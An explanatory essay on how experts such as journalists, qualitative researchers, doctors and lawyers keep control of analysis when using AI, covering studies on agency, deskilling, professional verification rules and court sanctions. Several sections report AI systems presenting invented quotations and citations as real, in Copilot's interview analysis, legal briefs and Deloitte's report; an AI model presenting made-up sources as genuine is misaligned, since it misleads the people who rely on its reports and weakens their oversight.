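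Many of these complaints concern early products, and agents that work inside an expert's own files could fix some of them. The radiologists couldn't ask their tools questions. The tools couldn't learn from corrections, because US rules didn't allow a medical AI system to keep changing after approval. In 2024, most UK journalists who knew how far their employer had integrated AI called the integration limited or non-existent. Some of the German journalists expected the technology to improve.

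An agent with access to a researcher's papers and notes can read her highlights without asking her to repeat them. It can show evidence wherever she prefers and stop after each step so she can decide what to do next. The New York Times's Epstein Files Engine already works partly this way: it searches the newspaper's own archive, and reporters can question it repeatedly. Repeated questioning resembles Pirolli's loops more than a single request for a finished report does. Mismatches in order and layout therefore seem solvable with better design.

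Access to files doesn't guarantee that an agent will understand them. The agents tested on DAYJOB had the working files, and even the best model failed most of its attempts, although scores are rising quickly.

Experts can also write down how they work. Ramachandran, Jha and Ramasubramanian (2026) tried this in *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* for an agent that finds NASA's Earth science data. Experts and developers, helped by other AI agents, specified how the agent should interpret a request, use its tools and check its results. The researchers compared this agent with one that had the same model and tools but was built without this process.

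On 621 computer-generated questions, the new agent ranked the right dataset first 71.7% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the other agent. On 43 questions written by experts, the new agent's top five results included 27.2% of the right datasets, compared with 20.2% for the other, a difference equivalent to about three questions. Even the better agent's top five left out nearly three quarters of the datasets the experts were looking for, although finding a dataset is usually more routine than interpreting one.

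The hardest mismatch to fix is that the AI lacks knowledge the expert has. The reporter could dictate everything she remembers about the former employee with a grudge, but she doesn't yet know which impression will matter. Her newspaper could run an AI model on its own computers to keep confidential material from an outside company. That would reduce the risk of a leak, but a source who agreed to talk to one reporter hasn't necessarily agreed to let her put his words into an AI system.

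A tool that fits her work better may also not satisfy the researcher who wanted to write her own verbs. Even if an agent had read all her papers and chose the same verbs she would have, she might still want to choose them herself.

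## Why do experts want to keep control even when the AI is accurate?

Some experts do the analysis themselves because they find it satisfying and believe they come to understand the material by working through it. Both reasons would still apply if the AI made no mistakes. Many also fear losing skills they stop using, though the evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

Research on how people use computers distinguishes two kinds of agency. Causal agency is control over the decisions in a piece of work and how to carry them out. A person has identity-based agency when her work fits her professional values and she helps shape those values over time. The reporter with the leaked documents has causal agency if she decides which payments to pursue and how to search for them. She has identity-based agency if the investigation is the kind of journalism she believes in and helps her become the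 reporter she wants to be.

A person can have causal agency over work that doesn't match her values, or lack it over work that does. A reporter whose editor dictates every step of an investigation she cares about has little causal agency, but the work may still match her values. Another may be completely free to choose how she rewrites 30 press releases a week and see no point in any of them. Similarly, an AI tool with many settings can leave someone in charge of work that no longer feels like hers.

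### What science journalists accepted and refused

Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used both ideas in *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, a study of 20 science journalists who were or had been freelancers. The researchers asked them about pitches, the short proposals freelancers send editors to sell a story. A pitch needs an angle, a reason why the story is new and a plan for reporting it, so writing one requires much of the judgement that goes into a full article. Freelancers aren't paid for writing pitches, which gives them a good reason to want help.

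In interviews of 60 to 80 minutes, each journalist looked at mock-ups of four imaginary AI tools and then ranked them.

| Tool | Who starts it | What it offers | The journalist's control | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch Critic | The tool, while she writes | Feedback on accuracy, clarity and bias | Accepts or rejects each suggestion | 10 |
| Pitch Suggest | The tool, using her past work and interests | Ideas and complete drafts, plus matching editors' calls for pitches | A few choices beforehand, small edits afterwards | 5 |
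| Pitch Assist | The journalist, in a chat | Information, ideas, drafts and feedback | Writes her own instructions and edits freely | 5 (with Pitch Refine) |
| Pitch Refine | The journalist, from a menu of tasks | Information, ideas and drafts | Settings such as tone and length | 5 (with Pitch Assist) |

Five people preferred Pitch Suggest, even though it left them the fewest decisions. They liked its search for editors who wanted stories on their subjects, not its automatic drafts. One compared the search to "introducing two people at a party" and leaving them to find out whether they liked each other.

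Most of the journalists were happy for an AI to look for datasets, earlier coverage and people to interview, as long as they chose what to use. They also welcomed its criticism of their drafts. They accepted its ideas for headlines and email subject lines because these didn't change the direction of the story, but the central idea had to come from the journalist. Almost all of them refused to put AI-written text into a pitch. One compared the work to cooking and said an AI could measure out the ingredients but not cook the meal, because "I like cooking".

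Nishal and colleagues identified nine values behind these choices. Five concern the craft of writing: autonomy, thinking through writing, fulfilment, a distinctive voice and perspective, and developing skills. The other four are ethical standards, efficiency, meeting editors' needs and building relationships with them.

A better AI would serve some of these values well by finding the right editor sooner and misreporting fewer studies. But it couldn't give the journalist the satisfaction or practice of finding an angle herself. It might also make pitches less useful to editors, who use them to judge whether a freelancer understands a subject and can write about it. Editors would learn less about her from a flawless AI-written pitch than from a clumsy one. Disclosing that an AI wrote the pitch would be honest, but the editor still wouldn't know what she could do.

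Pitch Refine had sliders for adjusting the voice of a draft. Several journalists objected strongly to this, although it looks like routine work because the facts stay the same and the journalist can undo any change. They had spent years developing a voice, were proud of it and believed that editors hired them partly for it. Some also worried that if an AI gave the pitch its voice, they would have to use the AI again to make the finished article match.

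One journalist noticed that Pitch Critic also suggested words, but felt that the sliders were different, probably because she can check Pitch Critic's suggestions against a source. If it flags "cures" in a story about a drug trial, she can look at the trial to see whether "reduces symptoms" is more accurate. She can't look up how surprised or doubtful to sound about the result. Picking a tone means deciding how much the finding matters and how far she believes it, which is part of the analysis.

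The journalists disagreed about which tasks to hand to AI. One enjoyed the puzzle of working out which publication would suit a story, while others called it busywork. Some wanted AI to name experts to interview, but others preferred that it suggest kinds of expert, because they expected a list of names to put white men first and wanted to think about the choice themselves. Several would accept an AI draft if they were exhausted or the story was formulaic, and early-career freelancers were especially interested in having AI write drafts.

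The study is good evidence of what these journalists value, but weaker evidence of what they would do, because they reacted to prepared scenarios rather than to tools that had saved them time. Freelancers also have to prove themselves with every pitch, which probably makes voice and honesty more important to them than to staff reporters.

Journalists want some of this control for their profession rather than for themselves as individuals. Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers in the Netherlands for *On Controlled Change*. The interviewees' newsrooms were writing guidelines, trying out tools and testing the tools' limits before adopting them. Dodds and colleagues see this as a way to protect professional authority, the recognition journalists earn through their expertise and standards. That motive is partly self-interested, because a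 profession benefits when its judgement stays in demand, whether or not readers benefit too.

Individual reporters may have little say in those decisions. Ruzicka's *Integrating Emerging Technology in Newsrooms Must Preserve Journalistic Agency* draws on interviews with more than 70 journalism professionals and found that most daily reporters were too busy to think about the long-term future of AI in their work. Ruzicka warns that newsrooms that rely on technology companies' products could lose control over which tools they use, who receives their data and perhaps which stories they tell.

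### Whether editing a draft can replace writing one

Of the nine values, the one that matters most for higher-level analysis is probably that writing is a way of thinking. Suppose the reporter starts to write that the construction company bribed officials through the consultancy. In the second paragraph she has to say what the consultancy did for its money, and she realises that she doesn't know. She goes back to the files and finds an invoice for a site survey, so she looks for the survey. What she learns may change her story by the time she finishes the draft.

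If an AI writes the draft, it might correctly state that the files contain no evidence of work by the consultancy beyond one site survey. She checks the claim, finds that it's correct and moves on. Had she written the draft herself, she would have had to think about what evidence of real work would look like and whether the company would have kept it. She may also find it harder to answer her editor's questions, because she knows what the draft concludes but not which alternatives it leaves out.

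Most of the journalists in Nishal and colleagues' study believed something like this. One said that if something else wrote the first draft, "I've lost some of the understanding". Another compared writing a pitch to going to the gym, which is unpleasant but does you no good if somebody else does it for you.

One could reply that editing is thinking too. Newspaper editors, PhD supervisors and senior lawyers spend much of their time improving other people's drafts, and that work takes thought. Some of the journalists' comments support this. One expected even a list of bad headlines to help, because seeing how not to do it would give them a better idea. Another said that comments on a draft would make a writer think harder about what she was trying to convey.

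But an expert who edits an AI's output starts from the AI's answer. One journalist feared that after seeing an angle from an AI, "you don't see it in any other way", whereas ideas on a whiteboard would all seem to have equal potential. Nishal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people fixated on an AI's output instead of exploring other ideas. In another experiment they cite, writers who adapted whole paragraphs from an AI felt less ownership of their work and less satisfaction than writers who received single sentences, although their writing improved. This supports the journalists' fears about fulfilment, but it also shows that readers may benefit when writers take more from an AI.

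An editor mostly checks whether a draft is right, while a writer also has to work out what to say. Editors are therefore better at catching unsupported claims than at noticing questions the writer didn't consider. Senior editors can often notice these questions anyway, but they usually wrote many drafts before they edited other people's, and they can ask the writer what she left out.

So the order of the work may matter more than who writes the first draft. A reporter who explores the files and forms a view before reading an AI's draft has something to compare it with. Several of the journalists wanted to explore widely before asking for an AI's ideas, largely for this reason. The evidence is mainly what writers say about their own thinking, though. A proper test would compare how well people understand a subject after writing about it and after editing an AI's draft.

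### Qualitative researchers who refuse AI

Some researchers reject AI for all reflexive thematic analysis, a method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed. A researcher using it reads interviews or other texts repeatedly and develops themes from them. She treats her background and assumptions as part of the analysis and examines how they affect her interpretation. Two researchers are not supposed to arrive at identical themes, so agreement between them isn't a measure of quality. Nishal and colleagues used this method to analyse their interviews.

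In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries declared generative AI incompatible with such methods. Glessmer (2026) summarises their three grounds:

1. Generative AI can't make meaning.
2. People should do qualitative research.
3. AI does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content.

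The first two objections don't depend on how good the AI's themes are. If the method consists of a person interpreting what others have said in light of her own experience, an AI that produced the same themes would not have carried out the method. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) reach a similar conclusion about labelling passages by theme, and call generative AI methodologically invalid for qualitative inquiry.

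Some researchers who replied accept many of the concerns but not the ban. In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, Greenhalgh shares the worries about meaning, bias and environmental harm, and proposes separating AI-led from human-led analysis. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that total rejection could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer object that generative AI isn't one method, because it includes many models, some of them open, which researchers can configure for their own purposes.

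De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, wants to replace the argument about principle with the practical question of whether a person working with an AI can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. He reran part of an experiment in which Jowsey and other colleagues had asked Microsoft's Copilot to analyse five sets of interviews. One set came from a study of parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and the practitioners who support them. In that set, Copilot had found eight themes, all about the parents. It had made up seven of the eight quotations it gave and altered the other.

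De Paoli thought the experiment had asked for too much at once. Copilot had received all the interviews together, with one long instruction covering every stage of the analysis. He gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and split the analysis into steps. This produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners, many of which resembled those in the original study. He also found 20 quotations that both the AI and the original researchers had picked.

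This is convincing evidence that the first experiment underestimated what AI could do, and GPT-4o was already an old model. It's weaker evidence that the analysis was good, because De Paoli matched the themes himself, mostly by comparing their titles. His first attempt also produced no match for the original theme about trauma, and one appeared only when he analysed both groups together. More importantly, getting similar results doesn't address objections to how the AI reached them.

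In *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, Goh (2026) explains the refusal differently. He argues that qualitative researchers fought for decades to have human interpretation taken seriously, and that they now see AI as a return of the old threat from counting and computation. His best example is a study of 371 transcripts of children's classroom discussions. The human analysts had wrongly dismissed a pupil's personal anecdote, but the AI counted it as evidence for an argument. The disagreement made the analysts reconsider what they meant by reasoning, even though the AI had no reflexivity of its own.

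Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative research, and his claim about motives is hard to test. He also reports that the AI agreed with the human analysts 96% of the time, which is irrelevant for a method that doesn't aim at agreement. Even if he is right about identity, that wouldn't make the refusal unreasonable, because people can have good reasons for protecting a way of working that defines their profession.

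The refusal seems right on a narrow point but too broad as a rule. If an AI chooses the themes, the result isn't reflexive thematic analysis, however accurate the themes are, because the method requires the researcher to do the interpreting. But Goh quotes the signatories as calling AI inappropriate "in all phases" of the analysis. A researcher who develops her own themes and then asks an AI for passages that contradict them is still doing the interpreting, and she may examine her assumptions more closely. The environmental objection would apply to that use too, but it would apply equally to using AI for transcription.

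### Checking as a form of control

Other qualitative researchers have tried sharing the interpretation with an AI. Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) built DeTAILS, a program that suggests labels, called codes, for passages of text and then groups the codes into themes. The researcher can change, merge or delete the AI's suggestions at each stage. The program also discards any quotation that it can't find word for word in the source, which would have caught the quotations Copilot invented.

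Eighteen researchers, from beginners to people with more than ten years' experience, each used DeTAILS to analyse 30 discussions from a Reddit forum they knew. They took about 33 minutes. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the same work normally takes seven or eight hours by hand, though they didn't time anyone doing it that way.

Many participants saw checking the AI's codes as exercising their own judgement. One accepted a code but rejected the quotation attached to it because it didn't fit the code. Several described the AI as a partner or a second opinion and insisted the interpretation remained theirs. Their accounts support the argument that editing the AI's work also involves thinking.

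The program's records suggest that people can feel in control while changing very little. Sharma and colleagues compared the AI's suggestions with participants' final versions, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The average was 0.90 for the first round of codes and exactly 1 for the themes. By this measure, nobody changed how the AI had grouped the codes into themes, which is the most interpretive step. The AI may have grouped them well, or participants may have been tired or short of time by then, since each session lasted only about two hours and the data didn't come from their own projects.

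Sharma and colleagues also noticed that participants mostly questioned the AI rather than themselves. They asked whether a code fitted a passage, but seldom why they had expected to find that theme. This checking was narrower than the reflection that Braun and Clarke's method calls for. One participant felt "extremely lazy" and undeserving of the title of researcher. Another would have spent about a week checking the results before using them in a study, far longer than the half hour of analysis. Sharma and colleagues analysed their own interviews with the participants by hand.

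### Do experts lose skills when they use AI?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

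The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed between the autumn and the winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and differences between patients as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the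 most dangerous growths.

It's also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Three months seems a short time to forget something after 28 years of practice. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and become less attentive when it was off. That would harm patients just as much, but it should be easier to reverse.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. In it, 13 Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

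| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| While using AI | Not compared | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds of detection afterwards, relative to before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

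The Norwegian results don't refute the Polish ones. With only six experienced doctors, the Norwegian trial can't rule out a fall of up to about 24% in the odds of detection. It also counted only growths of at least 5 mm, so doctors could have become worse at spotting smaller ones without affecting the result. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the AI for the whole last phase, while the Polish doctors switched between days with it and days without it. If AI makes people less attentive rather than less skilled, only the Polish arrangement would reveal it.

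AI might even help beginners. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they used it, and their detection rate afterwards was no lower than before, although three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on their own. Six doctors are too few for firm conclusions, but neither study supports the fear that beginners who learn with AI will never learn to find polyps without it.

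Evidence from programming gives more cause for concern about beginners. In Anthropic's 2026 trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin randomly gave some developers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those developers did worse on a later test of how well they understood the tools, and on average they didn't finish the work significantly faster. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study, but the trial measured how well people learned something new over a short period, not whether they lost an existing skill.

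The developers who used the assistant to ask about concepts, instead of having it write all the code, learned more. This finding is less secure because the trial didn't randomly assign how developers used the AI, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes in its comparison of such studies. Those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway. In the paper's example of how easily observational data can mislead, students scored much higher on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes.

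Microsoft's 2025 survey of critical thinking is less direct evidence of skill loss. According to Nishal and colleagues, people who were more confident in AI reported less critical thinking when using it for work, and their effort shifted from gathering and combining information to choosing and fitting together what the AI produced. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show whether confidence in AI reduced critical thinking, since people may trust AI more with tasks that need little thought. Thinking less about one task also doesn't mean that a person has become worse at thinking.

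None of this evidence concerns the analysis that experts are most reluctant to delegate. Spotting a growth on a screen relies on perception, and the programming trial tested knowledge of particular tools. We don't know whether a reporter who delegates her investigations for five years becomes worse at weighing evidence.

### Why lost practice would weaken oversight

If experts did lose the skill, they would become worse at supervising the AI. The reporter has read dozens of similar contracts, so she notices that a payment is too large for a site survey. If an agent reads the contracts for the next few years, she may lose her sense of what a survey costs. She could still check whether the agent had copied the figure correctly, but she would be less likely to ask why it was so high. She would then take longer to review the agent's work and catch fewer errors.

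She would also have trouble noticing the decline. While the agent is usually right, she can approve most of its work without problems, and the errors she misses look to her like correct results. The Polish researchers could measure a change only because the AI was switched off on some days, and an expert who always works with AI has no such days to compare.

Nishal and colleagues make a similar argument about tasks that journalists were happy to hand over. One journalist welcomed AI advice on what a particular publication wanted, but called it a good shortcut "once you already are able to do this". The journalist had learned to judge this by reading many of the publication's articles. A newcomer who starts with the shortcut cannot tell good advice from bad. A newsroom that gives all its document-sifting to agents could therefore benefit from its senior reporters' judgement for years, then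 have trouble replacing them when they retire.

Some skills can be lost without harm, though. Few photographers can still develop film, and their pictures are no worse. If a computer can verify the result, as with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people can forget how to do some of the work by hand without letting errors through. The argument for staying in practice is strongest where an expert's judgement is the only check, as it is in most interpretation of evidence.

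That doesn't require her to do everything herself. She could analyse some cases without AI, or write down her own conclusion before she reads the AI's, as the radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study did.

### Boundaries that move

Experts don't always keep the decisions they mean to keep. Besides the artist who put the split at 60% AI, a musician Anthropic interviewed hated to admit that a plug-in had "most of the control". Others did keep their decisions, including a writer of gamebooks, in which readers choose how the story continues, who said the AI rarely drove the creative decisions.

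The boundary moves partly because people define it vaguely. The science journalists agreed that the core idea of a pitch should be their own, but disagreed about what the core was. One objected to an AI choosing which research papers to write about, and another to an AI suggesting the opening lines. A third wanted to start with their own idea, but was comfortable with an AI suggesting papers, titles and interviewees that might "spark a framing". An AI that supplies all three has done much to determine the story, even though the journalist never asked it for one.

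Money and tiredness also affect how much control experts keep. The freelancers who would accept an AI draft on a bad day didn't think doing so suited their values. One artist told Anthropic that they might have to keep using generative AI, and even start selling what it made, to keep up with the market. An expert who insists on writing her own drafts loses commissions to competitors who work faster.

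People probably find it easier to keep a rule about a whole task than a rule about whose idea something was. In Anthropic's general sample, a quarter of the people who felt anxious about AI's effect on their future had set limits on how they used it. One of them, an educator, always wrote the lesson plans without AI.

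## Who answers for the analysis when the AI is wrong?

The person or organisation whose name is on an analysis usually answers for it, even when an AI made the mistake. The AI has no licence, money or career to lose. If it misreads the files and the reporter wrongly writes that the construction company bribed officials, the company can sue her newspaper for libel.

The AI's developer may not have to pay much either. In its US terms of use from December 2024, OpenAI told users to check its models' output and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Courts have also rejected some claims against developers. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes a Chinese chatbot that gave a student wrong information about a university campus and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed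 his claim. It held that an AI is not a legal person whose promise binds the provider, that the provider had given adequate warnings, and that the student had shown no actual harm.

Cai thinks courts in China, Germany and the US are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing their systems' errors. But a lawyer who could recover money from an AI company would still owe her client and the court accurate work.

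### What professional rules require people to check

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, a lawyer may start from an AI's analysis but may not rely on AI alone for work that needs professional judgement, such as advising a client. Before filing anything in court, the lawyer must check the AI's citations and reasoning and correct any errors, including misstatements, missing precedents and misleading arguments.

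For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared an AI's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every contract in a large set. Some courts specify what must be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state court rule that requires anyone submitting a filing to verify that the authorities it cites "exist and are accurately cited".

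Medical researchers follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which many journals adopt. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, the publisher Longwoods' adaptation of the recommendations, bars AI from authorship because it can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors must disclose how they used AI and answer for everything it contributed. BCMJ's journal policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*, adds that authors should review and edit AI's output, which can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased.

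In August 2023, the Associated Press published standards telling its journalists to treat generative AI's output as unvetted source material, and to apply their editorial judgement and the agency's usual sourcing rules before using it. A reporter would therefore confirm a lead from an AI as she would a tip from a stranger.

None of these rules stops an expert from asking an AI for a first analysis. They make her responsible for the result but don't specify how thoroughly she must check an interpretation. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, but reviewing whether the AI has weighed 40 cases sensibly could mean ten minutes of work or two days. An expert who does the whole analysis herself is therefore stricter than her profession requires, but she avoids having to guess how much checking a court or an editor would later consider adequate.

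### A court fines a lawyer for invented quotations

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief that an AI had largely or entirely written. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the court's chief judge, Elrod (2026), explains what led to the fine.

Hersh was appealing on behalf of a colleague who had sued two companies over a car loan that he said an identity thief had taken out in his client's name. A lower court had ordered him and their firm to pay about $33,000 in legal fees for barely investigating the claim before suing. Hersh's reply brief contained 16 quotations that the judges could not find in the sources she cited, which were real court decisions for 15 of them and an opponent's brief for the other. The judges also listed five other serious misstatements, including her citation of a case as having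 reversed a penalty that it had upheld.

When the court asked for an explanation, Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. The judges searched the case summaries on the free legal websites she named and found none of the quotations. Asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court didn't believe her and concluded she had taken no steps to verify the brief. It would probably have been more lenient if she had been forthcoming. Her side had already won the appeal in January, when the court set aside the order to pay the fees.

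Elrod notes that false quotations from real cases are now common and harder to spot than invented cases. A lawyer can still check one quickly by opening the decision, but correcting an argument that rests on it takes longer. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who learned that his quotations didn't exist, removed the quotation marks and kept his inaccurate account of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court spared the firm and ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

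Lawyers also answer for work they pass to other people. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court sanctioned two immigration lawyers over briefs that cited nonexistent cases. According to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*, the lawyers first blamed typing mistakes, then conceded that their brief writers had probably used AI without permission. Each paid $2,500 and lost the right to practise before the court for six months. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports a rarer case, in which a judge fined a California lawyer mainly for failing to supervise the colleague who had filed the invented citations.

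Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about such errors. The database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the US, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Of the US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

| Year | US cases involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
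| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to October | 361 |

Not all of these cases ended in punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 lawyers' cases. Among the 158 that listed a monetary amount, the median was $3,000. The figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. More lawyers were using AI each year, and judges and opponents were probably getting better at catching its mistakes.

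Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers hallucinated content, typically fake citations. A judge can prove that a quotation is false by looking it up. A lawyer who lets an AI choose a weak argument and supports it with real cases is more likely to lose the case than to be fined, and may never find out that the AI's choice was the reason. The database is therefore good evidence that lawyers have to check AI's sources, but it offers little evidence about what happens when they delegate judgement.

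### Deloitte refunds part of its fee

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's final report was dated July 4, 2025, and seven weeks later a journalist asked the department about the report's references.

Letters that DEWR, as the department is known, released under freedom-of-information law show what followed:

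1. On August 22, the journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. Deloitte had cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. An article by another scholar also appeared to be invented, and a real article had the wrong title.
2. Deloitte apologised and told the department that the errors were limited to badly transcribed references.
3. On September 2, Deloitte told a different department, Finance, that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that the AI had probably contributed to the errors.
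4. On September 9, DEWR complained that Deloitte had never told it AI was the cause. It asked for the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, to be repaid. Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.
5. On September 26, Deloitte sent a corrected report and stood by all its findings and recommendations.

Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that the new version of Deloitte's report had more than a dozen fewer references. The original had also included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In a letter of apology on October 14, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for failing to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes". CFO Dive later reported that the department had received a refund of about 22% of the contract's value. The page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework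 Assurance Review* (2025) records another revised version in February 2026.

Deloitte said the AI made its mistakes in formatting footnotes, which is routine work and far from higher-level analysis. The department still wrote that the errors could undermine "the substance and credibility of the analysis". That worry was reasonable, because a client who finds invented books in the footnotes can't easily tell whether anyone read the real ones. Transcription errors also don't fully explain the article with the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte had cited it to support a principle of software design, but the article was about conditions on welfare payments.

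An expert who draws the conclusions herself can therefore still be blamed for an AI's mistakes elsewhere in the work. The penalty can also be much worse for some people than for others. Deloitte refunded a fifth of one fee, while a freelance reporter with three invented sources in a story might not get another commission.

### When an expert ignores a correct AI

Lawyers get into trouble for trusting AI too much, but a radiologist may face more blame for overruling it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, 1,334 US adults acted as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The five versions of the story differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether its finding matched hers, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology.

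Jurors were more likely to find a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too, according to Penn State's summary of the study. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that this could leave a radiologist worse off than if she had missed the same abnormality without AI.

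Information about the AI's mistakes reduced the extra blame, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. That makes sense, because if half of an AI's warnings are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one isn't necessarily careless, but a juror who hears only about the warning that was right will probably think the radiologist was.

In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor more reasonable for accepting an AI's advice to give the standard treatment. Giving the standard treatment after rejecting the AI's advice to use an unusual one brought no similar benefit.

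These were short written cases, without expert witnesses or jury deliberation, so actual verdicts could differ. If actual verdicts are similar, a radiologist who disagrees with an AI has a reason to order another test that she considers unnecessary. She might also prefer not to use the AI, because then there would be no record that it was right. The reporter could face a similar problem in a libel case if an agent had warned her that a document looked forged and she published it anyway, because the company's lawyers would want to see that warning.

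### What colleagues think of people who use AI

Using AI can also hurt an expert's reputation, even when the AI has made no mistake. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll, PNAS, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Participants who imagined using an AI tool at work expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace than if they had used a different tool. They were also less willing to tell managers and colleagues about it.

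Their expectations were largely right. Other participants read descriptions of employees and rated those who got help from AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring exercise, managers who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, but managers who often used AI preferred such candidates. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. It may therefore fade as more managers use AI. However, the participants were judging strangers from brief descriptions, and a colleague with a good record might be judged less harshly.

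In Anthropic's 2025 interviews with 1,000 people from the general workforce, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague declared that they hated AI, and didn't tell anyone about their own process. The 69% figure suggests that the worry is common, though people may mention stigma without suffering from it.

Stigma discourages people from following the rules on disclosure. If a medical researcher reports that she used AI, reviewers can check the places where it tends to fail, but they may also think less of her. If she doesn't report it, they won't know to check. Deloitte's client didn't know either until someone outside the project noticed the missing books.

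### Whether a signature adds any oversight

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's 2019 paper, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Much of the blame fell on the operators who had misread the situation.

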